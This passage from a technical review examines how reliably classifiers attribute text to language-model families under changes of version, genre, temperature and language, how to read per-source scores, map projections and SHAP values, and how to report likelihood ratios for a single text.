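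*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) uses part of this design. It had three models rewrite abstracts with prompts ranging from light proofreading to a full improvement in fluency, to test whether rewriting removes traces of the author's native language. Its main results average over the three prompts, but an experiment on model attribution would need to report results for each prompt separately.

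Geng and colleagues have already produced half of the material for this test by having eight models rewrite the abstracts of 2,000 papers. If the same models wrote new abstracts from the papers' titles, a researcher could check whether Claude and DeepSeek are still so hard to tell apart. The older models would still have to be available, and developers tend to withdraw models after a few years.

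## Testing the classifier on new versions, subjects and languages

A classifier can also confuse two families because they have changed since it was trained. For example, a classifier trained on one version of Gemini and one of Claude may confuse newer versions of the two. Retraining it on the newer versions may fix this, but couldn't if the two families wrote alike.

To find out how much such changes matter, researchers test a classifier on texts that differ from its training texts in a known respect, such as model version, kind of text, sampling temperature or language.

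### New versions and new kinds of text

Ko and colleagues trained classifiers on the oldest version of each family in MAABench, then tested them on the three later versions, on patents and forum questions, and on both changes together. Guessing would give an accuracy of 20%.

| Method | Familiar texts | New kinds of text | New versions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 99.7% | 98.0% | 84.3% | 74.3% |
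| Encoder after Sun and colleagues (2025) | 99.6% | 95.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| DA-MTL, another encoder | 99.6% | 95.3% | 71.1% | 65.0% |
| Sniffer | 76.0% | 64.5% | 52.0% | 47.6% |
| StatEnsemble | 74.4% | 58.1% | 38.9% | 32.3% |

Accuracy on familiar texts is a poor guide to accuracy on new versions. ATLAS and the encoders score almost the same on familiar texts but differ by at least 12 points on new versions. Sniffer and StatEnsemble go from within two points of each other to 13 points apart. Results can also vary between training runs of a single method. Ko and colleagues trained an encoder called OTBDetector three times with different random numbers. It scored between 99.4% and 99.6% on familiar texts, but 60.9%, 64.6% and 65.0% when both the versions and the kinds of text were new.

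ATLAS loses 1.8 points on new kinds of text and 15.4 on new versions. When both change, it loses 25, which is more than the sum of the separate losses, about 17. A text usually contains several clues to its family, and one change may leave enough of them for a correct answer while two may not. The new instructions that came with the patents and forum questions may also have added to the loss.

More training text from the same versions helps only a little. Raising the number of texts per family from 1,000 to about 30,000 improved ATLAS's accuracy on new versions from 80% to 84%. With 1,000 texts, it was already more accurate than every encoder trained on the full set. Building ATLAS on a language model with 7 billion parameters instead of 0.5 billion added 9.4 points on new kinds of text but only 4.5 on new versions. A researcher with a fixed budget would probably gain more by collecting texts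 from a second version of each family, although Ko and colleagues didn't test this.

### Why ATLAS mistakes newer Gemini texts for Claude's

ATLAS assigned 32.5% of the texts from later Gemini versions and 13.7% of those from later GPT versions to Claude, and these mistakes make up about 59% of all its errors on new versions. When the kind of text changed too, the shares assigned to Claude rose to 52.5% for Gemini and 24.2% for GPT, so ATLAS labelled more of Gemini's texts "Claude" than "Gemini". In both tests, it still recognised over 92% of Claude's texts and at least 76% of Mistral's and Llama's.

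Accuracy fell further as versions became more distant from the training version. On GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest GPT version, ATLAS no longer outperformed OTBDetector.

Despite these errors, ATLAS could still separate human from machine text when Ko and colleagues tested it on new versions. It ranked a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one practically every time. The models therefore seem to have changed relative to one another without becoming more like human writers. Similarly, *M4* (2023) reports that a detector trained on ChatGPT's answers from March 2023 still worked on answers from that September.

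One explanation is that newer Gemini and GPT models have moved towards Claude's style, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 seems to have done. ATLAS still recognised most of Mistral's and Llama's later texts, so not every family did so. Llama's high recall is unsurprising because some of its versions are very alike. Modarres and colleagues used a small neural network to compare the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.3, and it told them apart only 66% of the time.

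Another possibility is that ATLAS's Claude class is too broad. If the model adapted to Claude predicts almost any polished prose fairly well, ATLAS will tend to attribute unfamiliar texts to Claude, whoever wrote them.

The choice of training versions may also matter. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is the newest of the five training models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 came out in the summer of 2025, and the Mistral and Llama models are older still. If models from the same period write in similar ways, ATLAS may have learned to treat the style of 2026 models as a sign of Claude, because no other family in the training data had it. A recent release date can't be the only explanation, though, because in the three-family test for distillation, ATLAS assigned over 90% of the texts from two recent models, Grok-4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to GPT.

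A few further runs could help to decide between these explanations:

- **Reverse the order of time.** Train on the newest version of each family and test on the older ones. If the Claude class is too wide, many older Gemini texts should also go to Claude. If newer Gemini models moved towards Claude, or the uneven release dates caused the errors, few should.
- **Replace only the Claude training texts.** Use a Claude version from mid-2025 and repeat the original test. If newer Gemini texts still go to Claude, they resemble a style that Claude has had for some time. If they don't, they share only Claude's recent habits, which may be common to models of that period.
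- **Compare old and new pairs directly.** Train one classifier on Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude model of the same age, and another on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Opus 5. Lower accuracy on the newer pair would support the idea that the families have moved closer. The texts should be short extracts of perhaps 50 words, since accuracy near 100% on both pairs would hide any difference.

The easiest check is to run MAABench's human texts through ATLAS, which requires no training. MAABench contains over 35,000 of these texts, and none belong to the five families. The results would show whether ATLAS usually labels unfamiliar writing as "Claude".

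### Temperature, model size, rewriting and essays

In *OpenTuringBench*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) tested several other changes. They gave 41,426 headlines from the news site HuffPost to seven open models with between 4 and 11 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The original articles formed the human class.

The classifier, OTBDetector, uses an embedding network trained to place texts from the same source closer together than texts from different sources. It assigns each new text to the source whose average embedding is nearest. The table gives its F1 score, averaged over the eight sources. Guessing would score about 0.125.

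| Test texts | F1 |
|---|---|
| News articles like those in training | 0.997 |
| News written at a temperature of 0.7 | 0.983 |
| News written at a temperature of 1.0 | 0.838 |
| News with larger versions of Llama and Qwen | 0.995 |
| The models' own articles, which they then rewrote | 0.871 |
| Human articles that the models revised | 0.286 |
| Human articles that the models continued | 0.148 |
| Essays | 0.510 |

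La Cava and Tagarelli generated all the training articles at a temperature of 0.01, where a model almost always picks its most probable next token. The classifier probably learned stock phrases that appear less regularly at 1.0. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that temperature has only a modest effect on text, but even a modest change can hurt a classifier trained on texts from only one temperature. Training texts should therefore cover the range of temperatures likely to be used for the texts the classifier will label.

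Replacing the small Llama and Qwen models with versions of about 70 billion parameters lowered the average score by only 0.002. Because only two of the eight sources changed, the drop for those two could be larger, but only about 0.01 each. This fits the earlier finding that Llama 3.1 8B and 70B are unusually hard to tell apart. Models of different sizes that a developer trained in much the same way can write more alike than successive releases do.

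The scores for revised and continued human articles are close to guessing, and the human label is not the main reason. It could explain part of the difficulty, because classifiers are marked wrong for labelling a lightly revised article "human", although a person wrote most of the words. But when Ko and colleagues reran the tests without the human class, OTBDetector was still right only 31% of the time on the two kinds of mixed text together, and ATLAS 42%, where guessing gives 14%.

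The essay result depends much more on the classifier. In the rerun, ATLAS identified 95.7% of the essays correctly, while the four encoders identified between 41% and 62%. The same encoders were right about 95% of the time on new kinds of text in MAABench. One likely reason is that MAABench's training set has four kinds of text, while OpenTuringBench's has only news. A classifier trained on a single genre can't easily learn which features of a model's writing stay the same across genres. The two benchmarks also differ in their models, text lengths and prompts, so a better test would be to train one copy of the same encoder on one genre and another on four, with the same total number of texts.

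### From one language to another

*Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* tests classifiers on news articles in 18 languages. The candidates are human writers and seven models: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral, GPT-3.5, Aya, OPT and Eagle. Each source supplied about 1,000 training texts and 300 test texts per language.

When trained on all 18 languages, the two best methods, both built on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, have a macro F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.125 for guessing. One of them scores 0.97 on Slovak but 0.91 on English and 0.85 on Chinese. The researchers suggest that English is difficult because language models are most fluent in it and their styles converge. Models may also make more errors in languages in which they are less fluent, and each model's errors could help to identify it.

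Classifiers trained on one language perform much worse on others. The next table shows results for mdok, one of the two best methods. The "mixed" training set combines English, Spanish and Russian and is the same size as each single-language set.

| Test languages | Trained on English | Trained on Spanish | Trained on Russian | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
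| Romance | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Slavic, Latin script | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Slavic, Cyrillic script | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Hungarian | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Greek | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Arabic | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Chinese | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

After training on English, mdok does no better than guessing on Greek, Arabic and Chinese. Training on Russian transfers best overall, even to languages in other scripts. The researchers attribute this to Russian's many word endings, which they think encourage a classifier to learn deeper patterns than English does. They found similar transfer from other Slavic languages. However, rich case endings are unlikely to be the main reason, because Bulgarian has lost nearly all its noun cases and still works as well as Russian. Eight of the 18 test languages are Slavic, which raises the overall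 average for Slavic training but doesn't affect the results for Hungarian, Greek, Arabic or Chinese.

The training languages also affect which sources are hardest to identify. When mdok is trained on all 18 languages, it scores lowest on Mistral, Eagle and Vicuna, though still about 0.94. When it is trained only on English, its score on Llama 2 drops from 0.96 to 0.31. Confusion with Vicuna, a descendant of Llama, may explain part of the drop.

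These scores for single sources need care. The researchers calculated each one from that source's texts alone, so precision is always 1 and the score depends only on recall, R:

F1 = 2R ÷ (1 + R)

A score of 0.31 therefore means that mdok correctly labelled about 18% of Llama 2's texts. OPT scored 0.89, a recall of about 80%, because mdok tended to use "OPT" as its default label when its confidence was low. In languages it wasn't trained on, mdok also gave that label to many texts from other sources. Its precision for OPT was therefore low, so the high recall doesn't show that OPT was the easiest source to identify after training on English.

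After training on Russian, the catch-all for uncertain texts was Eagle. The researchers think the classifier assigns such texts to OPT and Eagle because their style varies little, but this doesn't explain why the catch-all changes with the training language. The candidate models were the same in both tests, so the training data must be part of the reason. Claude's high recall in MAABench could have a similar cause.

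A new genre can lower a classifier's score more than a new language does. The researchers took the classifiers trained on all 18 languages and tested them on social media posts, which included four additional languages. Macro F1 for mdok fell from 0.93 to 0.20, and no method scored above 0.24. ATLAS lost less than two points on MAABench's patents and forum questions, so a good result on one new kind of text doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

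### Retraining when new models appear

OTBDetector needs complete retraining to recognize a new model, which La Cava and Tagarelli say becomes less practical as the number of models grows. Updating a classifier with only the new model's texts is quicker, but can make it worse at recognizing the old models because the embeddings shift.

Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When New Generators Arrive*, propose a method called RidgeFT that avoids this by training the embedding network once and then freezing it. RidgeFT reduces the variation that texts from one source show among themselves, much of which comes from topic and length, and converts each embedding into a longer list of features by a fixed random formula. For each source it stores the number of texts, the sum of their feature lists (q), and a table of summed products for every pair of features (A). The classifier's weights then come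 from a single equation:

W = (A + λI)⁻¹B

A is the sum of the tables for all sources, and B contains each source's q in its own column. RidgeFT weights these sums so that large classes don't dominate. I is the identity matrix, and the constant λ keeps the weights from becoming too large. The program can add a source using only that source's texts, because it can update A and B without the old texts.

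In a test that started with five sources and added a sixth, RidgeFT had a macro F1 of 0.886, 0.037 higher than the best competing method. It scored 0.902 on the original sources but 0.804 on the new one. The frozen network was trained to separate only the original five, so a new source may look hard to identify just because it was added later. Adding the same sources in a different order would show how much of the gap comes from the order.

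In RidgeFT's tests, every model had its own label, even when two came from the same family, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. A researcher who wants to identify only the family could keep separate labels and group the predictions by family afterwards, or add a new version's texts to the family's existing sums. Separate labels are probably safer if the new version writes very differently from the old one.

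Not every release requires an update. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examines how well a detector recognises abstracts that 23 model versions from three companies had rewritten. It proposes the difference in vocabulary between a new version and earlier ones as an early warning that the detector needs attention. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

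JSD = H(average of P and Q) − [H(P) + H(Q)] ÷ 2

P and Q are the two versions' word frequencies, and H is entropy, which measures how evenly the frequencies are spread over the words. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence ranges from 0, when the frequencies are identical, to 1, when the versions have no words in common. Suppose the old version uses "big" 80% of the time and "large" 20%, and the new one does the reverse. Their average is an even split, which has an entropy of 1. Each version has an entropy of 0.72, so the divergence is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

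For attribution, a researcher would also have to compare the new version with the other families. A small change in Gemini's vocabulary might bring it much closer to Claude's, while a larger change in Mistral's might bring it no closer. The training data should still include text from old versions, because people will keep submitting and publishing it.

### A procedure for testing under change

A researcher can test for all three kinds of change with one collection of texts, provided that every source answers the same prompts:

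1. Choose at least three versions of each family, three genres and three languages. Match the families' release dates as closely as possible.
2. Hold out one version of each family, one genre and one language. Train the classifier on the rest, so that it sees at least two of everything.
3. Test it on new prompts with familiar versions, genres and languages. This gives the baseline.
4. Change one thing at a time: first the version, then the genre, then the language. Keep the instructions and temperature the same. Finally, change all three together, since the combined loss may be larger than the sum.
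5. Repeat the whole test with a different version, genre and language held out. Include a run that trains on newer versions and tests on an older one.
6. For each test, report every source's recall with its interval and the full confusion matrix. With 300 texts per source, a recall of 90% has an interval of about 86% to 93%.

Human writers have no versions, but their writing can change too. The researcher can hold out human texts from a different year or a different group of writers and report recall for them in the same way.

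## Interpreting a high or low score for one source

Researchers often treat a source's score as a description of its style. They say that a model has a "fingerprint" if a classifier recognises it easily, and may describe one with a low score as bland, varied or close to human. Two studies of Japanese public comments show how much such statements can depend on the method. Both include the same 250 texts, 50 each from Claude 3.5, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Llama 3.1 and Perplexity. In 2025, Zaitsu and colleagues mapped the texts and found that Llama's were separate from those of the other models, which overlapped. In 2026, Zaitsu and colleagues made another map, on which Llama's texts overlapped with those of all the other models. Yet a random forest trained on the same features as the second map recognised Llama's texts almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.98 to 1.00.

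### Two maps of the same texts

Both studies counted function words, pairs of part-of-speech tags and phrase patterns. A phrase pattern keeps the function words in a phrase and replaces the other words with their part of speech, so *hon o* ("book" plus the particle that marks an object) becomes "noun + *o*". Each count is one dimension, so a text with hundreds of counts is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and a map has to show that point in only two dimensions.

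Zaitsu and colleagues made the 2025 map with multidimensional scaling (MDS). MDS starts with the distance between every pair of texts, which meant 101,025 distances for the study's 450 texts. They calculated these distances from the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the texts' feature frequencies. MDS then arranges the points so that distances on the map are as nearly proportional to the original ones as possible, as *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* explains.

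The 2026 map used UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), which links each text to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked texts together on the map and pushes others apart. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) explain in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that UMAP preserves neighbourhoods but not distances, while MDS (multidimensional scaling) is designed to preserve distances but often fails to show clusters.

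With ordinary straight-line distances, the kind of MDS used in 2025 can bring points closer together but can't move them further apart, so a clear gap on the MDS map usually reflects a real difference. UMAP, however, can exaggerate the differences between clusters, according to *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*. Llama's isolation on the MDS map is therefore better evidence than its overlap on the UMAP map, and it is consistent with the random forest results.

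The texts changed as well as the method. The 2025 map included 100 human comments, and its ChatGPT texts came from GPT-4o and o1 instead of GPT-5. MDS uses its two axes to show the largest differences in the whole collection, so the difference between people and models probably took up much of one axis and left less room for differences between the models.

The measure of distance may also have changed. Zaitsu and colleagues don't name the one they used for UMAP, but the program's default is straight-line distance, which weights common features heavily. Suppose two texts use one particle at rates of 10% and 12%, and a rarer expression at 0.1% and 1%. The particle adds about five times as much as the expression to the squared straight-line distance, but the reverse is true for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If Llama's texts differ from the others mainly in rarer features, this could explain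 why they were clearly separate on only one map. Running both methods on the 250 shared texts, with both measures of distance, would show which change affected Llama's position.

### Why overlapping sources can still be separable

Small differences in many features can add up to a large one. If two sources differ by d standard deviations on each of m independent features, and the features follow bell curves, the best possible accuracy is

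Φ(d√m ÷ 2)

where Φ again gives the share of a bell curve below a value. With a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, two features give an accuracy of 58% and 100 features give 93%. A map could show such a difference if one of its axes happened to combine the features in the right way. But neither MDS nor UMAP, as normally used, takes account of the source labels, so the axes may mostly reflect length or subject. A random forest learns from the labels and can use all the features.

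Two groups can overlap completely on a map even when they don't overlap at all in the original data. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) cut a 30-dimensional ball of points into two halves and mapped them with several methods, including UMAP. The halves overlapped completely on every map.

Maps can distort real data in the same way. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared maps of gene activity with the full data. One collection of mouse embryo cells contained two groups. In the full data, many cells had neighbours only from their own group, but the groups looked well mixed on the UMAP map. Chari and Pachter also found that a cell's neighbours on a map predicted its type less well than its neighbours in the full data. Lause and colleagues found that UMAP neighbours did about as well or better on the data they tested,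 and they defend such maps as a way to form hypotheses. Both teams agree that a map distorts distances, and Lause and colleagues recommend checking any finding in the full data.

Maps can also mislead people who use them to judge a classifier. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) describes an informal test with maps from four neural networks, one about 70% accurate and the others over 90%. Colleagues picked out the weak network only about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time by guessing.

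Zaitsu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the 2025 study had found its features ineffective for telling the models apart. That conclusion came from the overlap on the multidimensional scaling (MDS) map. The study's random forest had only separated human from machine texts, so nobody had tested whether a classifier could separate the models. When the researchers tested one using the same kinds of features, it was right at least 96% of the time.

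### One set of texts, two classifiers

The 2026 study also trained XGBoost, a gradient-boosting classifier, on the same 300 texts. The table gives F1 for the random forest (RF) and XGBoost (XGB).

| Source | Function words, RF | Function words, XGB | Part-of-speech pairs, RF | Part-of-speech pairs, XGB | Phrase patterns, RF | Phrase patterns, XGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
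| Claude 3.5 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Copilot | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Gemini | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Perplexity | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Llama ranks first or second in every column, counting ties, so its high score doesn't depend on the choice between these classifiers. The lowest-scoring source varies much more. With the random forest, Copilot scores lowest on function words and part-of-speech pairs, less than 0.01 below Claude, and Claude scores lowest on phrase patterns. With XGBoost, Copilot, Gemini or GPT-5 scores lowest, depending on the features.

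Gemini's score changes most between the two classifiers. Using part-of-speech pairs, the random forest recognised 48 of Gemini's 50 texts and XGBoost recognised 38, so XGBoost misclassified at least ten texts that the forest got right. Those texts contained enough evidence to identify Gemini, but a report based on XGBoost alone would have wrongly suggested that Gemini's grammar was hard to recognise.

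Copilot's F1 on these features also fell, from 0.95 with the forest to 0.86 with XGBoost. Both classifiers correctly classified 46 of its texts, so the drop came entirely from lower precision. The forest wrongly assigned one text to Copilot, while XGBoost wrongly assigned eleven. At least four of those eleven must have come from Claude or Gemini, because XGBoost made only seven errors on the texts of the other three models.

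Zaitsu and colleagues suggest that XGBoost did worse because each new tree concentrates on the texts that earlier trees got wrong. With few texts and many noisy features, XGBoost can learn chance patterns in the training data. They didn't tune its settings, so a tuned version might do better on Gemini.

A random forest isn't always the better choice, either. In *SiBot*, Iqbal and Kashem (2026) tested classifiers on TF-IDF features from two collections of answers to the same 3,000 prompts. On 22 classes, a random forest was 68.2% accurate and XGBoost 56.0%. On ten classes, the random forest was 58.1% accurate, behind XGBoost at 67.4%, a support vector machine at 71.8% and a nearest-neighbour classifier at 72.7%. A source should therefore score low with at least two quite different classifiers before anyone attributes the low score to its style.

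### What SHAP can and can't explain

Researchers often use SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to find out which features a classifier relies on. It borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For each text, SHAP calculates how far the classifier's prediction is from its average prediction, then divides that difference among the features.

Suppose a classifier gives "Gemini" an average probability of 0.20. For one text, including the word *yori* ("more") alone raises it to 0.50, including brackets alone raises it to 0.30, and including both raises it to 0.80. *Yori* contributes 0.30 if added first and 0.50 if added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.40. Brackets contribute 0.10 if added first and 0.30 if added second, so their SHAP value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.60, the full rise from 0.20 to 0.80.

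A SHAP value doesn't show how much the classifier's output would change if a feature were removed. If either of two features alone raised the probability from 0.20 to 0.80, and both together also gave 0.80, each would have a SHAP value of 0.30, even though removing just one would leave the probability at 0.80.

Zaitsu and colleagues summarised a whole collection by averaging the absolute SHAP values for each feature, then listed the ten features with the highest averages over all six models. Such a list can show that *yori* helped to identify Gemini, but not whether Gemini used it unusually often or rarely. It may also omit a feature that is decisive for one model and irrelevant to the other five.

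Among function words, GPT-5, Gemini and Copilot each had two dominant features, while the classifier used a wider mixture for Claude, Llama and Perplexity. The number of dominant features doesn't explain the F1 scores on function words, since Llama's score (0.98) fell between GPT-5's (1.00) and Copilot's (0.95).

The researchers explain Llama's overlap on the UMAP map by saying that the forest recognised it from subtle clues spread over many features. But in their analysis of all the features combined, they listed Llama among the models with only one or two distinctive features. A single strong feature could explain the overlap just as well, because it would have little effect on a distance calculated from hundreds of features. Plotting Llama's two or three most important features against those of the other models would show which explanation is right.

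SHAP results for *SiBot* need similar care. Its ten classes are five chatbots, human writers and four mixtures of human and AI work. The final classifier combines TF-IDF features with an embedding and is 92.4% accurate. Its most influential words include "things", "people", "frequently", "order" and "important". Iqbal and Kashem describe the top features as function words and general discourse words, and take them as evidence that the classifier relies on style, not subject. None of these five is a function word in the usual sense, although all are common in writing on many subjects. The shared prompts are better evidence that the classifier does not rely on subject. The list also leaves out the embedding, whose numbers have no names. The embedding must matter a great deal, because the same kind of forest was only 58.1% accurate without it.

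Iqbal and Kashem's scores for single sources are also hard to interpret. Their classifier recognised exactly 924 of 1,000 texts in each of eight of the ten classes. Even if all eight were equally easy, chance would normally spread the counts over a range of about 24, and Iqbal and Kashem don't explain the match. They also report AUC, the probability that a random text from a class gets a higher score for that class than a random text from another class. AUC runs from 0.80 to 0.99, and they use it to argue that ChatGPT is among the harder sources, but ChatGPT's recall, the share of its texts that the classifier recognised, is no lower than Claude's or Gemini's.

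### When a useful feature is not a stable trait

A feature can help a classifier detect one model's text but not another's. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, trained classifiers to separate human texts from those of eight models, using 14 measures of style. They then shuffled the values of one measure at a time in the training data and retrained. Shuffling lexical diversity, the share of different words in a text, lowered accuracy by 41 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B but made no difference for GPT-OSS 120B, which is from the same family.

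Lexical diversity was still among the five most useful measures in 13 of the study's 14 main tests, so it is one of the more dependable signs of machine text. Most other measures were useful only for certain models or kinds of writing. Shan and colleagues warn that even a consistently useful feature may be useful only because it is associated with some other difference between the texts.

The direction of a feature's effect can also depend on the task. In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) rebuilt a system from a 2023 attribution contest and added 26 measures of style. High lexical diversity favoured the answer "machine" in the detection task, but it separated the six models differently in the attribution task. Lexical diversity was the most useful added measure, but the gain from all 26 together was too small to distinguish from the variation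 between three training runs.

Some influential features have nothing to do with a writer's habits. A SHAP list in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* includes duplicated contractions, which probably reflect straight and curly apostrophes. To support a claim that Gemini favours *yori*, a researcher should count the word in new Gemini texts written from different prompts and compare its rate with that in other models' texts. If the claim is about the Gemini family, the new texts should come from several versions.

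### Four readings of a low score

With 50 texts per source, one source may score lower than the others by chance, so a researcher should check for this before explaining a low score. One way is to draw 50 prompts at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate every score from the answers to those prompts. If the same source comes last in nearly all of 1,000 such draws, its position is unlikely to depend on a few texts.

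Even a dependable low score has several possible explanations, which call for different checks.

| Reading | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More human-like | Add human texts of the same kind, and repeat with another classifier | Most of the source's errors are labelled "human" |
| More varied | Measure the distances between the source's own texts, using all the features | The distances are larger than for other sources, and the errors are its least typical texts |
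| Less distinctive | Remove the source it is most often confused with and retrain, then change the classifier | The score stays low and the errors move to several other sources |
| More advanced | Compare weaker and stronger models in several families, using the same prompts | The stronger model scores lower in most families |

The 2026 Japanese scores can't show that a model writes more like a human, because the test contained no human texts. The 2025 random forest classified both human and machine texts and made one error in 450, labelling a human comment as machine-written. It never labelled text from Claude, Copilot or Gemini as human, although their scores were among the lowest when the task was to tell the models apart.

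Human readers may judge a text differently from a classifier. Zaitsu and colleagues showed 403 people in Japan one comment from each source and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one.

| Source of the comment | Judged AI | Undecided | Judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 25.6% | 15.1% | 59.3% |
| Copilot | 33.3% | 11.7% | 55.1% |
| Human | 47.9% | 6.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4o | 42.7% | 12.9% | 44.4% |
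| Gemini | 41.9% | 14.1% | 43.9% |
| Perplexity | 52.9% | 12.4% | 34.7% |
| Claude 3.5 | 56.8% | 11.7% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 55.8% | 13.9% | 30.3% |

Readers judged o1's comment to be human more often than they did the real human comment. But by the study's measurements, o1's comments were on average no closer to human writing than GPT-4o's. They were slightly further from it in function words and part-of-speech pairs, and slightly closer in phrase patterns. The researchers conclude that more advanced versions of ChatGPT tend to deceive people more. But the survey used only one short comment per source, so while it gives a good estimate of how people react to those eight comments, it is a poor guide to how they would react to others by the same models.

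Shan and colleagues call GPT-OSS 120B "exceptionally human-like" because their classifier separated its text from human writing only 79.5% of the time. That test mixed five kinds of writing. When they trained a separate classifier for each kind, accuracy rose to between 84% and 96%. GPT-OSS 120B was still the hardest of the eight models to distinguish from people on every kind, so its rank is better supported than the description. A classifier can also mislabel a model's text as human for reasons other than style, as Gemini's copied reviews showed.

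On the 2026 UMAP maps, Claude's comments formed two separate clusters when the researchers used function words, and GPT-5's did so when they combined all the features. Zaitsu and colleagues suggest that each model may have more than one way of writing. Even if they are right, such variety needn't make a model hard to recognise, since GPT-5's F1 on the combined features was 0.99. The clusters could also have come from the prompts, which assigned different roles, such as citizen or business person. Colouring the points by role would test this.

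Spread on a UMAP plot is a poor measure of variety, so the distances have to come from the full set of features. The texts should also be equally long, because word rates vary more by chance in short texts. Perplexity's comments were about 60% longer than Claude's, so Claude's rates would vary about 26% more even if both models were equally consistent.

Copilot looks like a candidate for a less distinctive source, since the random forest missed four of its 50 comments whether it used function words, part-of-speech pairs, phrase patterns or everything combined. These may be the same four comments, in which case the low score reflects them more than Copilot's style in general. Reading them would be a quick check. The study doesn't report which sources the forest assigned these comments to, so it is unclear which neighbour to remove. However, Copilot had one of the two highest scores when XGBoost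 used phrase patterns, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of distinctive habits.

Larger models are usually more capable. Shan and colleagues tested two sizes from each of four model families, and the table shows how often the classifier correctly separated each model's texts from human ones.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 98.8% (20B) | 79.5% (120B) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 99.1% (7B) | 92.5% (72B) |
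| Llama 3 | 97.8% (8B) | 95.4% (70B) |
| Gemma 3 | 98.2% (12B) | 98.1% (27B) |

The larger model was clearly harder to detect in three families, but the size of the effect varied widely. Scores from different runs aren't comparable, as another result from the same study shows. When the researchers retested Llama 8B at the same temperature with 1,000 prompts instead of about 5,000, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 80.7%. Less training data is unlikely to explain all of that drop, because the classifier had only 14 features to weigh. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini scored 82.1% and 78.6% in another small run, so those scores can't show that they are harder to detect than Llama 8B.

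The Japanese studies don't support a simple link with progress either. In 2025, Zaitsu and colleagues suggested that Llama 3.1 might differ from the other models because it had fewer parameters. But the range they gave, 7 to 65 billion, is that of the first Llama models, and Llama 3.1 came in sizes up to 405 billion. In the 2026 study, the newest model, GPT-5, was the easiest to recognise from function words. It was also the only source whose texts didn't date from December 2024, so the forest may have learned to recognise a newer generation of chatbots rather than GPT in particular. Collecting new comments from all six services in the same week would remove that clue.

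## Reporting the likely source of a single text

The classifier in the invented matrix was 84.5% accurate, but that figure isn't the chance that the label it gives a single text is correct. For a text labeled "C", the label's precision, 70%, is a better estimate of that chance, but it holds only where the four sources are equally common.

### Weighing one label

The classifier gave the label "C" to 88 of C's 100 texts, 31 of B's, three of A's and three of the human writers'. A text is therefore about 2.8 times (0.88 ÷ 0.31) as likely to get the label "C" if C wrote it as if B did. Forensic scientists call this number a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival one. The absence of "upon" favours Madison over Hamilton by a likelihood ratio of 290 to 1.

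The chance that C wrote the text also depends on the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looks at the label. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) gives the rule, a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If only B and C are possible, the same label leads to very different conclusions:

| How common the two families' texts are | Prior odds (C to B) | Posterior odds | Chance that C wrote it |
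|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 1 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 74% |
| B twice as common | 1 to 2 | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| B ten times as common | 1 to 10 | 0.28 to 1 | 22% |

An analyst can measure the likelihood ratio in a test, but the prior odds depend on the case. An investigator may know, for example, that the suspect had a subscription to C and had never used B. If the analyst had already factored B's popularity into the result and reported only "22%", the investigator would have to remove that adjustment before adding the new fact.

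ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), an international standard on interpreting evidence, applies to all forensic disciplines. It includes likelihood ratios and categorical opinions among the types of opinion an expert can give. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) calls the likelihood ratio the logically correct framework.

A likelihood ratio needs a stated alternative. The label "C" is 29 times as likely for a text from C as for one by a human writer, but only 2.8 times as likely as for a text from B. Against "anyone but C", the ratio is about 7 if A, B and human writers are equally common, and close to 2.8 if nearly all the other texts come from B. A report should give the ratio for the closest alternative, with an interval. Here the interval is about 2.1 to 3.8, which is wide because the test had only 100 texts per source.

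### Checking the calibration

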